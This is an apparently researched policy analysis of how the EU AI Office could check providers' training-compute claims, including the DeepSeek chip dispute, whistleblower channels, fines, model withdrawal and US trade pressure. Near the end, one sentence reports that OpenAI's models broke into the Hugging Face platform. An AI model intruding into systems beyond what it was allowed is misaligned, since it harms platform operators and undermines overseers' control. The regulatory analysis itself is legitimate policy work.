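Epoch AI publishes the best-known outside estimates of training compute. When a developer has disclosed the chips and hours used for training, or the model's parameters and training tokens, Epoch applies the same two formulas as the Commission. For closed models, it has to rely on partial evidence, such as press reports about a cluster, or infer compute from benchmark scores, which has the same weaknesses as any estimate based on capability.

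Epoch grades its confidence in its compute estimates. The true value should normally be within about a factor of three of a "confident" estimate, a factor of ten of a "likely" one and a factor of thirty of a "speculative" one. Even a "confident" estimate therefore has a much wider range than the 30% margin that the Commission gives providers. For example, a "confident" estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP covers a range of about 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25.

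The most precise outside estimates also tend to rely most on the developer's own figures. Epoch can estimate DeepSeek-V3's compute closely because DeepSeek published the inputs, so the estimate cannot confirm that those inputs are true.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, shows how far off an informed estimate can be. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. In September 2025, DeepSeek published figures with a paper in *Nature* that put post-training at about 147,000 H800 GPU hours, compared with 2.788 million for V3, or about 5% of the combined hours. If DeepSeek's figures are right, the estimate was roughly four times too high.

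### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million, but the claim met with public disbelief in January 2025. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering evidence, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which US export rules barred it from buying.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, but of several types: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and many H20s, a much slower chip for the Chinese market. It believed that DeepSeek shared them with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two companies used them for trading, serving customers, and training. SemiAnalysis did not claim that V3's training run had used more than DeepSeek reported, but objected that people were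 mistaking the cost of that run for the company's total costs.

In June 2025, Reuters quoted a US official as saying that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the US government got this information.

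The public record establishes much less than this. DeepSeek acknowledged in its *Nature* material that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work, so its earlier account of its hardware was incomplete. No published document shows how many H100s or Blackwells it has, or that any of them were used for V3.

Even proof that the company had 50,000 chips would not refute the compute claim. If all of them had run as fast as the H800s used for V3 and trained only that model for 54 days, they would have performed nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is an upper limit on the company's compute over that period, and it doesn't show how much went into V3. The estimate from V3's reported parameters and tokens would still be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

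The report about Blackwells could matter more to a compute check because a Blackwell chip has more than twice the peak speed of an H800 at 16-bit precision. A provider that passed off Blackwells as H800s could state its chip-hours truthfully and still report only half the compute it used. A developer might do this to hide a breach of export rules, without considering the EU threshold. The AI Office should therefore treat the newspaper reports as a reason to ask for purchase records or serial numbers as well as a list of chip types.

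### Complaints and whistleblowers

People who have seen the records could supply better evidence than people who estimate from outside. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three ways to report:

- A complaints tool for the general public covers AI systems but excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55.
- A channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, covers those duties. The company must give its name, explain why it qualifies and make a reasoned case.
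- A whistleblower tool takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider. The Office can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

Downstream providers are unlikely to know much about compute, since model developers do not have to tell them the figure. They might still notice if a developer claims a larger cluster in a sales presentation than it has disclosed publicly. None of the three channels covers an independent researcher with a careful estimate, who would have to write to the Office or the scientific panel directly.

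An engineer who worked on the training run could send the job logs to the AI Office. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) to reports of infringements. The directive requires member states to forbid dismissal, demotion and other retaliation. It also covers people who learn through their work of a breach at another organisation. An accountant at a cloud company's Frankfurt branch who notices a customer's missing 2.5 million chip-hours could therefore be protected, even though the Office cannot make the cloud company hand over the bill.

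Someone employed outside the EU has much weaker protection. The directive works through the laws of the member states, and a court in Dublin cannot normally order a company in Texas to reinstate a dismissed engineer. The engineer would have to rely on local law. Since January 2026, California has protected certain safety staff at large AI developers when they report inside the company or to state or federal authorities, but not when they report to EU authorities. An engineer in Hangzhou could face prosecution if the authorities treated the logs as a state secret.

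Anonymity is the main protection for these people, and it has limits. If the Commission relies on a leaked log in a decision, the provider has a right to comment on the evidence and may be able to identify the source if, for example, only five people could open that file. It would be safer for the Commission to use the leak to write a precise request under Article 91 and base the decision on the provider's answer.

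### A worked case

Suppose a provider in Singapore reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^25, and the provider refuses to hand over its job logs. If the reported figure is accurate to within the 30% margin, the true value is between 4.2 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

With an error of a factor of three, the outside estimate's range includes 6 × 10^24, so the estimate does not contradict that figure. If the range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds the 10^25 threshold is about 73%. The chance that it is 7.8 × 10^24 or less is about one in six. With an error of a factor of ten, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls to about 61%.

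Applying the presumption would be risky for the Commission, even though both percentages are above one half. The EU courts also ask whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and the percentages depend on an outsider's judgement of how far off its own estimate might be. The provider's refusal to share its logs strengthens the Commission's case somewhat, but a provider can have other reasons to withhold them, such as hiding where it got its chips.

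What the Commission could lawfully decide depends on what else it has.

| Additional evidence | Decision the Commission could defend |
|---|---|
| Test results on a par with models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP | Designation under Article 52(4) |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but modest test results | Designation under Article 52(4), with a real risk in court |
| Invoices and an internal estimate that both indicate more than 10^25 FLOP | Designation under Article 52(1) for failure to notify |
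| None of these | No designation yet; evaluation under Article 92(1)(a) |

The provider's refusal to produce its logs at least makes an evaluation easy to justify. The most practical approach would be to test the model, then ask for its user numbers, then send the provider a draft designation that gives the compute as a range. The provider would then have to choose between producing the logs and accepting the strictest duties. If the model turns out to be weak and little used, the Commission should not designate it just to punish the refusal, since Article 101 already provides for fines.

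### What designation leaves unsettled

A designation under Article 52(4) would settle which duties the Singapore provider owes from then on, but not whether training the model took 6 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure would still matter to a company that modifies the model, because the company's own status as a provider depends on whether its modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

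The designation also would not show that the provider should have notified the model earlier. Without new benchmarks under Article 51(3), the European Commission regards compute as the only trigger for notifying a newly trained model. A developer that reached frontier performance with 6 × 10^24 FLOP did not have to notify the Commission, even if the Commission later designates its model. To find a past breach, the Commission would have to prove that compute had exceeded 10^25 FLOP, or was going to, and that the provider knew this more than two weeks before any notification.

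Designation can produce new evidence about a model's compute. An open-source developer, for example, would then have to document its compute. But if it documented 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be admitting that it had failed to notify, so it has a strong incentive to repeat its earlier figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

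## Fines and market restrictions against a provider outside the EU

If the Singapore provider documents 6 × 10^24 FLOP after its designation and the true figure is 1.5 × 10^25, the Commission can fine it for the false entry. Whether the Commission collects the fine depends mostly on what the provider owns or earns in the EU.

### Four grounds for a fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider on four grounds, each of which requires intent or negligence. Only the first, infringing the Act's relevant provisions, normally requires proof about the compute itself.

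| Ground | Example in a compute dispute | Does the Commission have to prove anything about the compute? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Infringing the Act's rules | A false figure in the documentation, or no notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Yes: that the figure is wrong, or that the model crossed the threshold |
| (b) Not answering an information request, or answering incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly | Leaving a cloud company's invoices out of the answer | Not if the answer is missing or incomplete |
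| (c) Not complying with a measure requested under Article 93 | Refusing to correct the documentation | Only as far as the measure depends on it |
| (d) Not giving access to the model for an evaluation | Refusing to hand over the weights | No |

Ground (b) will usually be the easiest to prove. Suppose the Office asks for all cloud invoices and the provider leaves out the ones for 2.5 million chip-hours. If a whistleblower sends the Office copies of the missing invoices, the Office can show that the answer was incomplete without finding out what the chips were computing.

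The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds, so a provider that hides its logs risks the same maximum as one that understates its compute. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of turnover for a cartel but only up to 1% for a false answer, so a company can gain by obstructing an investigation. Under the AI Act, the Commission still has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and it would probably set the fine for a first refusal far below the maximum.

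Negligence is enough for a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a data-protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if its management knew nothing about it. On that standard, a provider that forgot to count a second cluster could be fined even if nobody meant to deceive the Office. The Office would find it hard to fine a provider that made an honest estimate, recorded its method and stayed within the 30% margin, even if the true figure was above 10^25.

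### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million.

- **Turnover of €400 million.** 3% is €12 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 3.75% of turnover.
- **Turnover of €20 billion.** 3% is €600 million, which is the cap.

A start-up that gives its model away and earns €10 million a year could in theory face a fine larger than its income, although every fine must be proportionate.

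It is uncertain whose turnover counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, a law firm's guide, takes it to be the turnover of the whole corporate group. If the €400 million company belongs to a group with sales of €20 billion, that reading raises its cap from €15 million to €600 million. But Article 101 refers only to the provider, while Article 99, which governs most other fines under the Act, uses the group-wide term "undertaking".

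Actual fines may be much lower than the caps. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, less than 2% of the maximum that law allowed. A similar fraction of €600 million would be about €10 million. The Commission must take into account a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice, which may reduce the fine for a signatory.

### Daily payments

A fine punishes a provider for withholding its logs, but once the provider has paid, it has little further reason to produce them. A periodic penalty payment, which grows each day until the provider complies, would work better in a dispute over records.

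Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose only fines, although it mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount. The Commission's procedural rules repeat the phrase in their provisions on time limits. These mentions probably do not allow the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis and an implementing act, such as the procedural rules, cannot create one.

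The July 2026 amendments further weaken the case for daily payments against model providers. The new Article 75c(5), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, expressly allows the Office to impose such payments, but only for the AI systems it supervises. The Office can do so when, for example, a company refuses an inspection or withholds information it has demanded by decision. The wording is awkward, but its most natural reading limits the payments to 5% of average daily turnover for each day.

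| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine over a model | Maximum daily payment over an AI system | Days until the payments equal the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €15 million | About €55,000 | 274 |
| €20 billion | €600 million | About €2.7 million | 219 |

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for proceedings under Articles 75c and 75d. They cover access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The consultation ran until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The rules apply to companies whose AI systems the Office supervises, so they will not let the Office impose daily payments in disputes about a model's compute.

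The Office's best substitute is to send a new information request and impose another fine if the provider refuses again. This is slow because each fine requires its own preliminary findings.

### From preliminary findings to the courts

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 also sets the procedure for fines. The European Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages, but annexes that serve only as evidence do not count towards the limit, so a provider can attach its job logs. A developer in Hangzhou would have to add a translation of any Chinese documents.

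The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It gets the documents the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider named in advance can read the unredacted file. If a cloud company supplied invoices, the provider's engineers may therefore have to explain a discrepancy in documents they can't fully read.

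The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. By then, the provider may no longer have its job logs.

A provider can challenge the fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The challenge does not in itself suspend the duty to pay, although in competition cases the Commission accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment until the judgment.

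No fine under Article 101 is publicly known.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026) lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the authorised representative
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at Union level
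- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

If a compute figure is wrong, the obvious measure is to ask the provider to correct its documentation. A missing notification is harder to address this way because the duty to notify is in Article 52, and Article 93, which provides for such requests, does not mention Article 52.

The Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This could settle a compute dispute in practice. A provider that insists it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP might agree to test its model for dangerous capabilities as if it had used more, though it would first have to accept that the model is classified as having systemic risk.

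The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall means getting the system back from users or disabling it. For a model, the effect of either measure depends on how the provider distributes it.

| Form of distribution | Restriction or withdrawal | Recall | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | The provider refuses customers in the EU | The provider closes existing EU accounts | Access through accounts outside the EU |
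| App | The provider removes the app from EU app stores and blocks its website there | The provider's servers stop answering installed copies | Copies that run entirely on the user's device |
| Open weights | The provider deletes its uploads | Nobody can retrieve the copies | Downloaded files, copies on other websites and models built from them |

A provider can shut off an API within hours, which would also disable every European product that depends on it. Withdrawing open weights has much less effect. If DeepSeek deleted V4-Pro from its repository account, European companies that had already downloaded the model could keep running it on their own servers, and others could download copies hosted elsewhere.

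An Article 93 request depends on the provider's cooperation. The Commission can address the request only to the provider, and Article 93 gives it no power to make internet companies block a model or make app stores remove it. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission's remedy is a fine.

The Office has a further option when a provider builds an app on its own model, because the Office supervises that app as an AI system. Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities require other companies to restrict access to a website or app, but only when nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. A doubtful compute figure alone would not meet that test.

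### Whether a compute dispute could justify withdrawal

A withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate", and under general EU law the Commission must choose the least restrictive measure that works. If a provider documents 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the Office calculates 1.1 × 10^25, the Commission can request a correction, fine the provider or designate the model. Withdrawing the model from the EU market over that difference would almost certainly be disproportionate.

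A withdrawal would be easier to defend if the provider also refused to hand over its logs, denied access for an evaluation and ignored the duties that follow from a designation, while outside tests suggested that the model could break into corporate networks. The Commission could then justify the withdrawal on the ground that nobody has assessed a dangerous model, without proving how much compute was used to train it.

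The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before the Commission has opened proceedings. These measures require a prima facie infringement (one that looks likely at first sight) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing notification might meet the first condition, but not the second.

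A provider could also question whether this power is valid, since the AI Act mentions no interim measures for models and Article 101(6) only allows the Commission to regulate the procedure for fines. The Commission would answer that it could already request a restriction under Article 93. That only partly answers the objection, because the regulation allows the Commission to "order" the restriction rather than request it, and to do so without an evaluation or completed proceedings.

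### Collecting a fine

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes Commission decisions that impose a payment on a company enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic. Enforcement then follows that country's civil procedure, and only the EU courts can suspend it. Under the implementing regulation, the power to enforce a fine expires five years after the decision becomes final, but each step the Commission or a member state takes to collect the fine restarts the period.

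A fine can be collected from a company that has no building in the EU. If a developer in California sells API access to a bank in Munich, a German court could order the bank to put what it owes on unpaid invoices toward the fine. An app store may also owe the developer subscription income from European users. If the Commission fined a parent company, its subsidiary's bank account is harder to seize, but the parent's shares in the subsidiary can be seized.

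Article 299 has no effect outside the EU. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and courts in Singapore follow a similar rule. A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a fine if the Chinese government objects to the investigation. A developer with no office, customers or bank account in the EU may therefore never pay the fine.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, built a facial-recognition database from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. Four EU data-protection authorities fined it for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

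| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with the first decision | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The penalties against Clearview total €95.7 million, and no payment is publicly known. The Dutch authority also threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, but its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called it unenforceable. He said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and was not subject to EU privacy law.

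The second French decision shows that daily penalties do not always secure compliance. France had ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France and to delete the data it held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. The €5.2 million penalty covered 52 days, and Clearview had still sent no proof of compliance.

The Dutch authority then said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. If the complaint succeeds, the managers could face arrest when travelling in Europe. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only against providers, so the Commission could not hold a provider's directors personally liable.

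Clearview is an extreme case because it had no European sales to lose. If a model provider also had no European sales, the Commission would struggle to show that the AI Act applied to it. The closest equivalent to Clearview is a developer that releases its model weights for free in Europe and earns its money elsewhere.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, gave the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot 20 days to say what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January.

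The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. It imposed no fine at that stage, and no later fine is publicly known.

The order was only partly effective. New users could not get the app from the Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could often still use it, and many could reach the website. DeepSeek's model weights also remained available for download. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which obliged the two companies to consider removing it.

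DeepSeek has negotiated with at least one European authority despite its position on jurisdiction. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. This suggests that a company may deny being subject to EU law and still negotiate when the request is modest. A request for training records asks for much more than a clearer warning, so the case does not show that DeepSeek would send its job logs to the AI Office.

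### Whether access to the EU market is a strong enough lever

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies follow EU rules because the market is too large to give up. A simple calculation supports her argument for a big provider. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that makes a quarter of its sales in the EU sells €5 billion a year there, more than eight times the maximum fine. It would be irrational to leave the market to avoid handing over job logs, unless the logs contained evidence of something much worse than a false compute figure.

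In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Companies have more often held back a single product. Meta stayed in Europe but restricted access to its models in the EU. In 2024 it withheld a model that processes both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 barred companies based in the EU from using the model directly.

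A provider is more likely to avoid compute checks by withholding one model from the EU than by leaving the market entirely. It could release its older models there and hold back the newest until the Office stopped asking for its logs. If it had already sold the new model in the EU, the Commission could still fine it for what it did before withdrawing the model, and could collect the fine from the provider's remaining EU business.

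Pressure from the United States could also deter the Commission. On 21 July 2026, American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301, a provision of US trade law that lets the government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act that month, and on 24 July Trump announced an investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

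In October, a Washington group called Public Policy Solutions began a six-figure advertising campaign for the investigation. The group also wants the US government to review its contracts with European companies, according to *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState. On 22 November, Politico cited three people who said the US Trade Representative was preparing such investigations, according to *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS. Six days later, in Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), the group's co-founder, John Czwartacki, was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation.

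Four months after Trump's announcement, the investigation had apparently not formally started. The United States proposed tariffs on EU goods in November, but the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's summary, *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs* (2026), gives excess industrial capacity as the reason. None of these reports names the AI Act as a target. That may be because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the Act's rules for AI models.

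The Commission has investigated despite the pressure. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, a month after Trump's threat, and again in November. Some European politicians want it to do more. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

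The Commission takes little political risk by sending a request, but it would take much more by fining an American company several hundred million euros. The Google fine suggests that the Commission is willing to take that risk over conduct it has investigated thoroughly. It may be less willing over a disputed estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine for refusing to hand over records would be easier to defend in Washington, because the Commission would not have to prove how much compute the model used.

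The threat of American tariffs hardly protects a Chinese developer, so the Commission has more political freedom to act against one. But if the developer mainly gives its weights away, it may have few assets in the EU to seize, and there may be no effective way to withdraw the model.
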